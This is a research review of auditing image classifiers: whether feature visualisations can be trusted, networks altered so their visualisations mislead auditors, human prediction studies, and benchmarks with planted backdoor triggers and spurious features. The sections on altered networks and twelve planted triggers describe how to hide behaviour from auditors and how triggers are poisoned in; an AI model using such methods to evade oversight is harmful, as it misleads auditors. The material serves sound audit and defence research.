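Their first alteration adds a small detector that distinguishes photographs from images under optimisation. For photographs, the altered unit responds as it did before. Otherwise it passes on a response from another source, so optimising an image for a feather unit can produce a picture of a donut or the Mona Lisa. The detector classified 99.49% of its test images correctly. Altering every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet) in this way reduced ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

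The second alteration needs no detector. Visualisations usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added a response that is zero within the range photographs reach and dominates above it. The visualisations of all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then looked nearly the same, while the network's accuracy did not change. Its answers also stayed the same for every image in two other collections, one of which contains no ImageNet classes.

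Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation is unreliable for an outside auditor examining a network that someone else trained. They concede that a known trick is easy to detect. For example, an auditor might defeat the second alteration by limiting the search to activations that photographs also reach, but a developer could then adapt the trick. The altered networks prove that a complete split between the processing of artificial and natural images is possible, but they don't establish whether ordinary training produces anything like it.

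### Comparing activations layer by layer

To answer that question, Geirhos and colleagues examined an unaltered Inception-V1. They used the class scores in the last layer, because it is known what each of these units should respond to. They picked ten classes at random, synthesised ten images for each, and compared the activations of pairs of images in every layer. Their measure was Spearman's correlation, which compares the rank order of two sets of values. They then rescaled it:

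similarity = (ρ_vis − ρ_diff) / (ρ_same − ρ_diff)

where ρ_vis compares a photograph with a visualisation of the same class, ρ_same compares two photographs of one class, and ρ_diff compares photographs of different classes. If the three values are 0.25, 0.40 and 0.20, the similarity is 0.05/0.20 = 0.25. A score of 1 means that the visualisation resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of something else does.

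The score was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers. It rose in the last third, but some rise there is inevitable because the search directly raises a score in the last layer. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

To test whether any unfamiliar kind of image would score badly, the researchers took their reference photographs from the two further collections. Photographs of the same class in those collections still resembled each other more than the visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change in the source of the photographs is therefore not enough to explain the visualisations' low scores.

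The scores for early layers need some caution because photographs of the same class may be barely more alike there than photographs of different classes. If the gap is only 0.02, a change of 0.01 in ρ_vis moves the score by half a point, and the researchers left out only layers where the gap was below 0.01. The correlation compares values position by position, so a visualisation that repeats a pattern across the whole picture can score badly even if it activates the right channels. An auditor could check for this by repeating the comparison with each channel's average. The experiment also covers only one network and one visualisation method.

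A high score would not prove that a visualisation is right. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network trained on pictures of cows in fields. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check without showing that the unit does not respond to the cow.

### What the theorem rules out

Geirhos and colleagues also ask whether a better visualisation method could be guaranteed to work. They treat a unit as a function f that gives each image a response between 0 and 1, and assume a perfect method that supplies the images with the highest and lowest responses, along with the responses themselves. The auditor then has to predict f(x) for some other image x.

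Guessing the midpoint between the two responses is never wrong by more than half the range. By the theorem, no method of predicting from the visualisations is guaranteed to do better for general networks. For any unit and any such method, there is another unit with identical visualisations for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range on some image.

Two pixels, a and b, each between 0 and 1, are enough to see the difficulty. Take the units

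f₁ = 0.9a + 0.1(1 − b)

f₂ = 0.1a + 0.9(1 − b)

f₁ and f₂ both respond most to (1, 0), with a value of 1, and least to (0, 1), with a value of 0, so their visualisations are identical. But f₁ gives 0.9 for the image (1, 1), while f₂ gives 0.1.

The researchers then asked how much an auditor would need to know about a unit in advance for a guarantee to hold.

| What the auditor knows about the unit | Can predict the response | Can tell whether it is nearer the highest or the lowest |
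|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is part of a neural network | No | No |
| It is part of a network trained to minimise its errors | No | No |
| How fast the response can change as the image changes | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is piecewise linear, only ever rises (or falls) with its inputs, or is convex | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of two or more inputs | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input, or constant | Yes | Yes |

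The result for weighted sums depends on limiting each pixel to a fixed range. If the search subtracts a penalty on the size of the whole image, as Simonyan and colleagues did, the best image is proportional to the weights, which are (0.9, −0.1) for f₁ and (0.1, −0.9) for f₂, so an auditor can tell f₁ from f₂. But an auditor can rely on this only if the unit is a weighted sum, and units in deeper layers are not.

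The theorem rules out a guarantee based on extreme images alone, and Geirhos and colleagues note that it extends to the photographs that excite a unit most. It does not imply that visualisations usually mislead. The misleading counterparts in the proofs are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but nobody knows how often training produces them. The theorem also doesn't apply once an auditor measures the unit's response to further images. This fits the researchers' advice to use feature visualisation to explore a network, not to confirm a conclusion.

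### Can people predict a unit's response?

Experiments can measure how much visualisations help people predict what excites a channel. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), participants studied reference images for a channel of Inception-V1 and then chose which of two new photographs excited it strongly. The main experiment had ten participants. They were right 82% of the time with synthesised references and 92% with photographs, and they answered faster with photographs. Without references, they were close to chance.

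This task does not test the main argument for synthesised images, which is that optimisation separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. If that is true, someone who has studied the visualisations should be able to tell which part of a photograph matters to the unit. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a 90×90-pixel square covered. The covered square was at the position that reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that excited the unit more.

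The study involved 323 online workers and two experts. The results come from 50 workers in each of five conditions, and each worker completed 18 main trials.

| Reference images | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesised | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |

People did no better with a mixture of photographs and synthesised images, or with photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. The experts scored only one to six points higher than the workers. Simply choosing the copy whose main object remained visible, without considering the unit, was right 63% of the time. Synthesised images therefore gave people some useful information, but no advantage over photographs in the task that should have favoured them. The square had a fixed size and may not have fitted the part that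 mattered, which limits how well anyone could do.

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that photographs may have been more helpful in the first task because the network processes visualisations differently from natural images. Another possible explanation is that photographs are easier to compare with other photographs. The practical consequence for an audit is the same either way, because the auditor wants to predict what the network does with photographs.

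Both tasks used images that excite a unit unusually strongly. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, 2023) made the choice between two photographs slightly harder by taking them from just inside the extremes of the unit's range. When the reference images were synthesised, accuracy fell almost to chance. A visualisation may therefore explain a unit's most extreme responses but not its more common ones.

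### Are newer networks easier to interpret?

The 2023 study also compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet to much larger and more recent designs, using 767 units and responses from more than 1,900 participants. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and photographs were better references than synthesised images for all nine. Synthesised images from a ResNet-50 trained to withstand misleading changes were more helpful than those from the ordinary version, but photographs were still far more helpful.

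Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a model that judges how similar two images look. Its scores for individual units correlated with human scores at 0.80, about as high as the noise in the human data allows. They could then test more than 70 million units in 835 networks. GoogLeNet was the most interpretable, and more accurate networks tended to score lower. The reference images were photographs, so the result concerns the units and not the quality of visualisations.

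A later study, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), found a flaw in the two-photograph task. Participants also see images that excite the unit weakly, and they can use these to rule out the wrong answer. The study replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which should have reduced accuracy to 50%, but it was 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. In the 2023 study, the ResNet had scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the transformer's score is further above its baseline.

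The flaw casts more doubt on comparisons between networks than on the advantage of photographs. Borowski and colleagues also tested people with a single strongly activating reference image and no weakly activating one. People still did better with photographs, with 73% accuracy against 65% for artificial images.

Colin and colleagues therefore used a different task, in which participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to respond. The features came from sparse autoencoders. On a scale where 50 is chance, an ordinary vision transformer trained on class labels scored 86. Four newer models of similar size scored lower: CLIP 79.7, DINOv3 79.6, SigLIP 71.4 and DINOv2 71.0. In a second task, people described features in words, and the model trained on class labels again did best. Across both experiments, 377 participants passed the quality checks.

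Features that responded in a small area were easier to interpret, which may explain part of the gap, but this conclusion is tentative because the study covered only six models. A more direct warning for auditors is that people were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, even though DINOv2 scored lowest on the clicking task and descriptions of its features agreed with one another least.

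### Generated and real concept images

An auditor who suspects that a network relies on grass could generate pictures of grass instead of collecting them. The auditor could use these pictures to compute a concept vector, which is the average activation for images of the concept minus the average for unrelated images. The auditor then measures how much this vector contributes to a class score.

Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, compared concept vectors from generated and real images. They tested 41 concepts, including textures, materials and objects, with three image generators and four convolutional networks. They compared the vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was 0.54 for Flux and GPT-Image-1 and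 0.59 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Similarity varied widely between concepts, from 0.16–0.31 for "cast iron" to 0.71–0.87 for "honeycombed".

Even these values may overstate the similarity. The real and generated vectors are both computed by subtracting the same average of unrelated images, which can make them point partly in the same direction whatever the concept.

The generated images were also less varied. When Astolfi and colleagues used CLIP to compare images of the same concept, the average similarity was 0.74 for real images and between 0.86 and 0.91 for generated ones. The prompts may partly explain this, since all textures shared one template and all objects shared another.

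In the next test, the most relevant to an audit, the researchers used an image editor to remove each concept from photographs of a class, such as the grass around golf balls, and measured how far the concept's importance score fell. The score fell by an average of 0.031 with real concept images but only 0.013 to 0.016 with generated ones. An auditor who used generated images could therefore underestimate how much a network relies on a cue. The editor may have changed other things too, but with real concept images, larger falls in the score tended to accompany larger drops in the network's confidence.

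### Controls for a probe image

An auditor can learn where a finding comes from by changing one part of the test at a time.

| Control | If the finding persists | If the finding disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Same network with untrained weights | The architecture, image processing or probe method can produce it alone | Training created it or made it strong enough to see |
| Second architecture, same training data | The data or the probe method is a likely source | The first architecture is a likely source |
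| Several kinds of noise | It does not depend on one distribution of pixel values | It may be specific to one kind of noise |
| Noise with the statistics of photographs | It is more likely to occur on photographs | Unnatural contrast or fine detail may have caused it |

**Untrained weights.** The auditor should try several random sets of weights, because a single set can produce an accidental pattern. A finding that disappears with random weights may still come from the architecture. Lin and colleagues found that training can greatly increase the effect of zero padding, so a padding artefact can be almost invisible in an untrained network. This control can also expose a misleading picture from an image generator. If a unit with random weights yields an equally convincing lawn mower on grass, the grass came from the generator.

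A second network used as a check should differ from the first in the component suspected of causing the artefact. Two convolutional networks may use the same zero padding, in which case agreement between them does not rule out the padding as the cause.

**Kinds of noise.** White noise gives every pixel an independent value, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. This matters even for a simple edge detector that subtracts one pixel from the next. If both pixels have variance σ² and their correlation is c, the variance of the difference is

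2σ²(1 − c)

For white noise, c is 0 and the variance is 2σ². If c is 0.9, the variance is 0.2σ², so typical responses are about a third as large. White noise therefore produces much larger responses in edge detectors than photographs of the same contrast do, and later layers receive unusual input.

**Realistic statistics.** One option is to keep the strength of each frequency in a photograph and randomise how the waves line up. The result has the photograph's balance of coarse and fine detail but no recognisable objects. For synthesised images, Görgün and colleagues' method goes further by matching activations to those of real photographs. It sorts the values in each channel and pulls the lowest towards the photographs' lowest, the next towards their next, and so on. If a channel has the values 5, 1 and 9 and the reference values are 2, 4 and 3, the targets are 3, 2 and 4.

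An artificial image made to match photographs in certain layers will tend to resemble them in those layers, so the auditor should test the similarity in other layers. Görgün and colleagues found that matching only the first and last blocks of a ResNet-50 was enough to produce good pictures, so the auditor can use the middle blocks for the test.

**Activation similarity.** For a synthesised image of a class, the auditor can repeat the comparison by Geirhos and colleagues. A blank or noise image has no class, so it needs a different test. The auditor could record each channel's average activation on each of a thousand photographs, then count how many channels the probe image pushes outside the middle 98% of those values. A new photograph from the same source should push about 2% of channels outside. If a probe image pushes 40% outside, the network is in a state that photographs rarely produce.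 A finding from that image could still be correct, but the auditor needs to confirm it on photographs before relying on it.

### Why architectural artefacts need less realism

The researchers used a blank image to correctly predict where the traffic-light detector would miss real lights, even though such an image would probably fail any test of realism. They could check the lines it revealed directly in the feature maps of road scenes, so the image only had to make those lines easier to see.

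Learned features are harder to check in this way. The photographs that activate the "dumbbell" unit may not show whether it responds to arms, because most of them could contain both dumbbells and arms. Until the auditor has tested the two separately, the claim that the unit responds to arms depends largely on the synthesised image, so it matters a great deal whether the network processes that image normally.

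Even for an artefact, the effect may be stronger or weaker in the probe image than in a photograph. In the earlier row of ones, zero padding lowered the end value by 0.333 in the first layer. If the values near the edge of a photograph are 0.2, the loss is 0.067, and if they are 0, there is no loss. Later layers can amplify the difference or remove it.

Photographs also have their own position patterns, such as a bright sky, so a line in their mean feature map is not necessarily an artefact. Shifting the crop distinguishes padding artefacts from these patterns, as it does in vision transformers, because a padding artefact stays at the same distance from the border.

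Some artefacts depend on image content, so finding them requires realistic images. High-norm tokens in vision transformers are an example, and an auditor should look for them in photographs from the start.

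## Testing an audit on models with known flaws

An auditor who reports five flaws can test each one on photographs, but those tests don't show how many flaws the audit missed. Counting the misses requires knowing in advance what is wrong with the network. Researchers therefore build flaws into networks on purpose, as Borji and Lin did with the small cross in their training digits, and then test whether people using an audit tool can identify them.

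The miss rate is the share of real flaws that the audit misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless features that it reports as flaws. Neither is informative alone, because an auditor who calls every feature a flaw will miss nothing. Both also need a baseline, such as guessing or a much simpler tool.

### Twelve planted triggers

In a common version of this test, researchers train a network to give a particular wrong answer whenever a chosen visual trigger appears in the image. Security researchers call this a trojan or backdoor. An ordinary test set rarely reveals it, because few if any of its images contain the trigger.

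In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They mislabelled a small share of the training photographs and trained the network for two more rounds, which lowered its accuracy on unaltered photographs by 2.9 percentage points.

For the patch triggers, they pasted a 64×64-pixel picture at a random place in one of every 3,000 photographs. They blurred its edges so that the network could not simply learn to detect sharp edges. For the style triggers, they repainted one whole photograph in every 3,000 in the style of another image. For the object triggers, they changed only the labels of photographs that already contained the object, about one in 1,500.

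Half of the patch and style triggers work on only one class. To plant these, the researchers also added the trigger to photographs of other classes without changing the labels, so the network had to learn the combination of trigger and class.

The table shows how often each trigger produced the wrong answer and how many people identified the trigger when they saw images from every tool in the study.

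| Trigger | Kind | Works on | Wrong answer | Success rate | People who identified it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Any image | Bullfrog | 95.8% | 70% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any image | Albatross | 93.3% | 73% |
| Green star | Patch | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% | 55% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% | 35% |
| Jaguar | Style | Any image | Vizsla (a dog) | 98.1% | 12% |
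| Elephant skin | Style | Any image | Ice cream | 100% | 4% |
| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% | 7% |
| Wood grain | Style | Ladles | Capuchin | 82.0% | 7% |
| Fork | Object | Any image | Cicada | 30.8% | 88% |
| Apple | Object | Any image | Bucket | 38.7% | 94% |
| Sandwich | Object | Any image | Cellphone | 37.2% | 96% |
| Donut | Object | Any image | Spoonbill | 42.8% | 45% |

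### How well people identified the triggers

Casper and colleagues tested seven existing synthesis methods and two new ones. Each method produced 100 images per trigger, and the researchers kept the ten that best met the method's own objective. They then surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw images from one method, and the tenth saw images from all nine. For each trigger, participants chose from eight possible answers, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

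The table averages the results for each kind of trigger. The first seven rows are the existing methods.

| Method | Patch | Style | Object | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR (a patch or pattern, with penalties on its size) | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Feature visualisation of internal units, using waves | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Feature visualisation of the class score, using waves | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
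| Feature visualisation of internal units, drawn by a small network | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Feature visualisation of the class score, drawn by a small network | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch (pixels optimised to force the wrong answer) | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Patch from an image generator, made by adjusting its internal values | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Patch from a retrained image generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
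| SNAFUE (real image patches that resemble the generated ones) | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

Even with all nine methods, people missed about half of the triggers, and the advantage over the best single method was not statistically significant. Some of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses. If a share k of participants recognise the trigger and the rest guess, the expected score is k + (1 − k)/8. For a score of 49%, k is about 42%.

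Some scores were far below chance. Only 1% of participants identified the strawberry from the class-score images drawn by a small network, although this method had the highest average for patches (62%). Guessing would almost never produce a score that low, so the images must have led people towards a wrong option. Participants also had a list that contained the right answer, and an auditor doesn't have such a list.

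The researchers gave CLIP the same test, using it as a cheaper, automated judge. Its average confidence in the correct answer was between 6% and 21%, depending on the method. People did better and were more consistent, so the researchers recommend human trials for now.

Style triggers were the hardest to identify, even though they almost always worked on the network. One likely reason is that many of the methods search for a compact patch, whereas a style changes the whole image. TABOR, which the researchers adapted to cover the whole image for these triggers, did best on them, but its success rate was only 27%. People may also find a style harder to recognise than an object. The survey format may account for some of the gap, because the answer options were words for object triggers but pictures for patches and styles.

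### Methods that highlight image regions

Other tools produce a map of the parts of an image that contributed most to the network's answer. These tools can't discover a trigger that is missing from the auditor's images, so Casper and colleagues gave them an easier task. They supplied images that contained a patch trigger and measured the correlation between each map and the patch's location. They tested 16 methods on 100 images and two networks, a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19.

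The baseline was a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes, consistently beat it. Five other methods did modestly better than the baseline on average. This is a poor result for the rest, since the patch covered about 8% of the image and nearly always determined the network's answer.

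### The 2024 competition

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) describe a follow-up contest in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. One challenge was to beat the 49% record on the 12 known triggers. Yun and colleagues did so by retraining an image generator to produce patches that caused the wrong answer without resembling the wrong class. Across the original study and the competition, at least one method worked for every patch and object trigger, but style triggers remained hard to identify.

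The other challenge was closer to a real audit. The organisers had hidden four more object triggers in the network, and entrants had to identify them without a list of options. Entrants knew that each trigger was an object and, apparently, which wrong answer it caused. The triggers were a spoon (which caused the answer "lawn mower"), a carrot ("drum"), a chair ("coho salmon") and a potted plant ("punching bag"). They were weaker than most of the other triggers, with success rates from 17.6% to 40.0%.

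According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the competition's web page, two of the five entries identified all four triggers, two identified three, and one identified only the spoon. One of the two entries that identified all four used words instead of pictures. Its method translates a word such as "carrot" into a direction in one of the network's layers, then measures how much a small step in that direction would raise the class score. *TextCAVs* (2024) presents the result as evidence that the method suits interactive debugging, in which a person tests one idea after another.

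The two most successful methods can compare the altered network with an unaltered one. The word-based method, for instance, can rank words by how much more they affect the altered network than the unaltered one. But an auditor looking for flaws that arose in ordinary training has no clean copy to compare with.

Four triggers are also too few to establish a low miss rate. If a method misses a share m of flaws, its chance of finding all n flaws in a test is (1 − m)ⁿ. A method that misses half would still find all four one time in 16. To show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5%, a method would have to find 59 flaws out of 59.

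Planted triggers make it possible to count a tool's misses, but a guess that doesn't match the planted trigger isn't necessarily a false alarm. One entrant guessed "boxing gloves" for the punching bag. Boxing gloves may well raise the punching bag score, because the two often appear together. If they do, the tool had found a real spurious feature that nobody planted.

### Two4Two and a plain grid of images

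Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, measured both misses and false alarms. They built Two4Two, a program that draws two kinds of abstract animal, each made of eight blocks. A "Peeky" has one pair of legs moved inwards, and a "Stretchy" has the same pair moved outwards. The researchers can adjust the legs, colour, block shape, posture and background separately.

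Animals whose legs were in an ambiguous position were more likely to be blue if they were Peekies and red if they were Stretchies. Peekies and Stretchies with clearly visible leg positions also differed in block shape. Background and posture were unrelated to the class. To check that the network had learned these biases, the researchers changed one attribute at a time. The network's answer changed in 41.7% of cases for legs, 7.1% for colour, 3.9% for shape and 2.6% for background. Changing colour or shape shifted the score in a consistent direction, whereas changing the background shifted it at random.

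The main study had 240 participants, and 192 remained after the researchers removed unsuitable responses. Each participant saw one type of explanation and judged whether each of the five attributes was relevant to the network.

The baseline was a grid of 50 images in five columns, sorted by the network's output from "very certain Peeky" to "very certain Stretchy". It used nothing from inside the network. A second group saw concepts, which were sets of images with highlighted regions that an algorithm had derived from one of the network's layers.

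The third group saw counterfactuals, which are versions of an image altered to change the network's score. The network was invertible, meaning that it could turn its final features z back into an image. Its score was w · z + b, so moving the features to z + αw changed the score by

α(w · w)

For w = (2, 1) and α = 0.4, the score rises by 0.4 × 5 = 2. Converting the new features back into an image shows what the change looks like.

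| Explanation | Correct overall | Missed legs | Missed colour | Missed shape | False alarm: background | False alarm: posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted grid | 80.8% | 14% | 41% | 7% | 4% | 30% |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% | 0% | 18% | 10% | 21% | 29% |
| Concepts | 32.2% | 54% | 68% | 68% | 81% | 68% |

Counterfactuals were not significantly better than the grid overall. They helped people find the colour bias but caused more false alarms about the background. The altered images also changed the background colour slightly, and some participants took this as evidence that the network relied on the background.

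Concepts did worse than guessing, which would be right half the time. A highlighted region can't show whether colour, shape or leg position matters when all three occupy the same part of the image. The concepts were also only weakly correlated with the network's output, so better ones might have helped more.

### Does looking inside add anything?

The study is evidence against the general claim that looking inside a network reveals more than looking at its answers. An auditor making that claim for a new tool should compare it with a sorted grid that takes the user no more time. The benefit for the colour bias suggests that internal access can help with a subtle cue, although the researchers had not planned to compare individual attributes.

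However, the grid had an important advantage because every attribute varied visibly in its images, so people could find the evidence. In the planted-trigger benchmark, an auditor could sort thousands of ordinary photographs without seeing a green star on a wallet, whereas synthesis can produce such a cue from the network alone.

Even in that benchmark, studying individual units worked less well than studying the class score directly. Casper and colleagues selected the ten units in the second-to-last layer that most increased the wrong class's score and synthesised images for them. With the better synthesis method, people identified 24% of the triggers from these images, compared with 37% from images made for the class score itself. The researchers suggest that the network represents a trigger across several units, and that many of the images showed features unrelated to it. Access to the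 weights was useful mainly for finding inputs that change the network's answer.

### Finding a flaw in order to correct it

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested whether existing methods can find and remove spurious features when data are scarce. They used five datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature |
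|---|---|---|
| Squares | Dark or bright square | Background brightness |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling or not | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Blond or not | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Healthy tissue or cancer | Colour cast from the hospital |
| Follicles | Stage of an ovarian follicle | Follicle size |

They used Follicles as it was and made two versions of each of the others, with 1,000 images per version. In one version, the spurious feature matched the class in 98% of images. A network that relied entirely on this feature would be 98% accurate on similar data, but its accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and feature would be 50%. For Squares, a ResNet-18 was 97.5% accurate on the biased validation images, but its average over the four combinations was 51.1% on balanced test images.

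The next table ranks five correction methods by their mean score over all nine versions. When a method required labels showing which images contained the spurious feature, the researchers supplied the correct ones.

| Method | How it corrects the network | Mean score | Versions on which it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFKD | Adds generated images in which the spurious feature changes but the class does not | 84.1% | 6 |
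| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to the feature's direction in a layer | 78.9% | 2 |
| P-ClArC | Removes that direction from the layer | 75.2% | 0 |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to the groups with the most errors | 71.3% | 0 |
| DFR | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | 68.8% | 1 |
| None | – | 64.7% | 0 |

CFKD used a second network, trained on balanced data, to check whether each generated image still belonged to its original class. This network stood in for a human expert, but an auditor may not have such a network. CFKD also failed to improve results on one version of Camelyon17, and the researchers could not tell why from the generated images.

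Finding the spurious feature was harder than these results suggest. Delzer and Bender tried to replace the correct labels with ones from SpRAy, a method that groups images by which parts of the image or of a layer contributed to the network's answer. SpRAy produced usable labels for only five of the nine versions, even though they knew what they were looking for. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so they drew the groups by hand on maps of the results.

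In one version of CelebA Smiling, ten photographs of unsmiling people had a strong watermark. SpRAy flagged 30 photographs, but only six were among those ten. For CelebA Blond, SpRAy often grouped photographs by background colour instead of gender. As with the boxing gloves, this could be a real bias that nobody planted.

The small validation sets were also a problem. Some groups contained only two images, so their accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and the researchers sometimes chose a poor correction because it happened to classify both images correctly. The ranking is therefore more reliable as a broad pattern than as a measure of small differences between methods.

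### Are planted flaws too easy?

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that planting tends to create a strong link between the trigger and the answer, so planted triggers may be much easier to find than real flaws. The competition report calls such benchmarks a basic sanity check. The argument for using them anyway is that a tool that fails on easy cases, such as a smiley face that works 96% of the time, deserves little trust on hard ones, such as a faint background cue.

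This argument is sound if planted flaws are easier in every respect, but the benchmark gives reason to doubt that. People rarely identified the style triggers, which were among the strongest, and found the weaker object triggers easiest to identify.

Planted triggers also differ from naturally learned cues in how they relate to the class. A fork has nothing to do with cicadas, so a tool must bring it out despite competition from normal features such as wings and legs. One competition team found that maximising the class score tended to hide triggers behind such features. Once the fork is visible, though, anyone can see that it doesn't belong. Grass may appear readily in a synthesised image of a cow, but it looks so normal there that an auditor may not recognise it as a flaw. Some competition entries penalised images that resembled the wrong class, which helps to isolate a fork but could suppress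 grass.

If a tool fails to find planted triggers, that is strong evidence that it will miss flaws of the same kind and weaker evidence that it will miss other kinds. Success is even weaker evidence that it will find natural flaws, which may be both fainter and harder to recognise.

Planted and natural flaws overlap. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that ordinary training can produce shortcuts that an attacker could exploit like planted triggers, and that some of the programme's methods can help find them. For future work, they propose testing whether trigger detectors raise more false alarms on clean networks with stronger natural flaws. A clear link would suggest that the detectors respond to both types of flaw.

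In the meantime, auditors can make planted flaws more realistic by using cues that plausibly accompany the class and planting them at several strengths. The colour bias in Two4Two, for example, changed only 7.1% of the network's answers, and 41% of people using the sorted grid missed it. If people using a tool miss cues below a certain strength, a clean audit with that tool is no evidence that weaker cues are absent.

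## Checking whether an internal finding predicts errors on natural images

Auditors can measure how well a tool works by planting flaws for it to find. In a normally trained network, nobody knows the flaws in advance, so the auditor has to turn each internal finding into a prediction about photographs and test it. The blank-image test of the traffic-light detector passed this check, but it involved a padding artefact in a single detector. The evidence is more mixed for learned features such as grass or bird feeders.

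### Writing the prediction down first

An auditor who sees a bird feeder in a synthesised image for "hummingbird" could treat almost any later mistake as confirmation. Recording the prediction and a threshold for failure before looking at any test photographs reduces this risk. For example, the auditor might predict that the network will label at least 20% of photographs of bird feeders without birds as "hummingbird", but at most 2% of photographs of similar gardens without feeders. If the first rate is 3%, the prediction has failed, even if the few wrong answers look striking.

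The test photographs must be different from those that led to the finding. If the auditor came to suspect the feeder by looking at the photographs that activate a unit most strongly, testing on those same photographs will exaggerate the feeder's effect, because the auditor picked them for their extreme activations.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about a network's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In a hypothetical example, a translation model has a unit that is active for male doctors. If every doctor in the training data is male and every man is a doctor, "doctor" and "male" describe the unit equally well, and only new data can distinguish the two descriptions. The same problem arises when hummingbirds and feeders appear together in images. Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods,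 including linear readouts and sparse autoencoders, and conclude that none currently meets all three standards. The ratings are their own judgement, and most of their examples come from language models.

The auditor also needs to check whether the network's outputs alone would have revealed the problem. If many of the errors on an ordinary validation set already involve feeders, the internal finding may explain them, but it isn't an early warning. Other simple baselines are checking the network's confidence and sorting a large photo collection by class score. Internal access is worth the effort if it helps the auditor predict failures that these baselines miss.

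### Confirmed findings and foreseen failures

Suppose an audit flags 40 features as spurious. The auditor tests each on new photographs, and 30 cause errors at the rate the auditor had recorded beforehand. The confirmation rate is 30/40, or 75%. Over the next year, users report 100 different kinds of failure, and 12 of them involve a flagged feature, so the auditor anticipated 12% of the reported kinds.

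The 75% figure means that a flagged feature deserves attention, but fixing every flagged feature would still have left 88 kinds of failure untouched, hence the 12%. With samples of this size, the 95% confidence intervals are about 60% to 86% for the first figure and 7% to 20% for the second.

Each rate needs its own baseline. If the auditor also tests 40 randomly chosen features that the audit did not flag, and 18 of them cause errors at the same rate, flagging has raised the chance of finding a harmful feature from 45% to 75%. If a colleague who saw only the validation errors predicted 25 of the 100 failures, including 9 of the 12 that the audit predicted, then the audit predicted three failures that the colleague missed.

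The failures must come from a source independent of the audit, because an auditor who finds them by looking for photographs with flagged features will seem to have predicted them all. The definition of a single failure also matters, since one camera pointed at a bird feeder could produce thousands of photographs that the network misclassifies for the same reason.

### Photographs with the feature but without the object

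The largest direct test is an earlier study, *Spurious Features Everywhere*, in which Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for features that can make a network assign the class's label when the object is absent. They used a ResNet-50 trained to withstand misleading changes to its input images, because it gives clearer synthesised images than an ordinary network.

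The layer before the class scores has 2,048 units. For one class, the researchers multiplied each unit's activation by its weight for that class, which gives a list of products ψ(x) that adds up to the class score, apart from a constant. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these lists vary most among the class's training photographs. The contribution of direction v to the score is

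α(x) = (1 · v) × ((ψ(x) − ψ̄) · v)

where ψ̄ is the average list for the class and 1 is a list of ones. Suppose there are two units, with ψ(x) = (2, 3) and ψ̄ = (1, 2), so the photograph scores 2 above the class average. The direction (0.6, 0.8) contributes 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96, and the direction (0.8, −0.6) contributes 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Together they account for the whole difference.

For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues synthesised an image for each of the 128 leading directions and kept the ten images that the network assigned to the class most confidently. One person then examined these images alongside training photographs and heatmaps, which took about 13 hours for all the classes. A second person checked the results, leaving 322 spurious features in 233 classes. One was the bird feeder, visible in 15% of the hummingbird training photographs.

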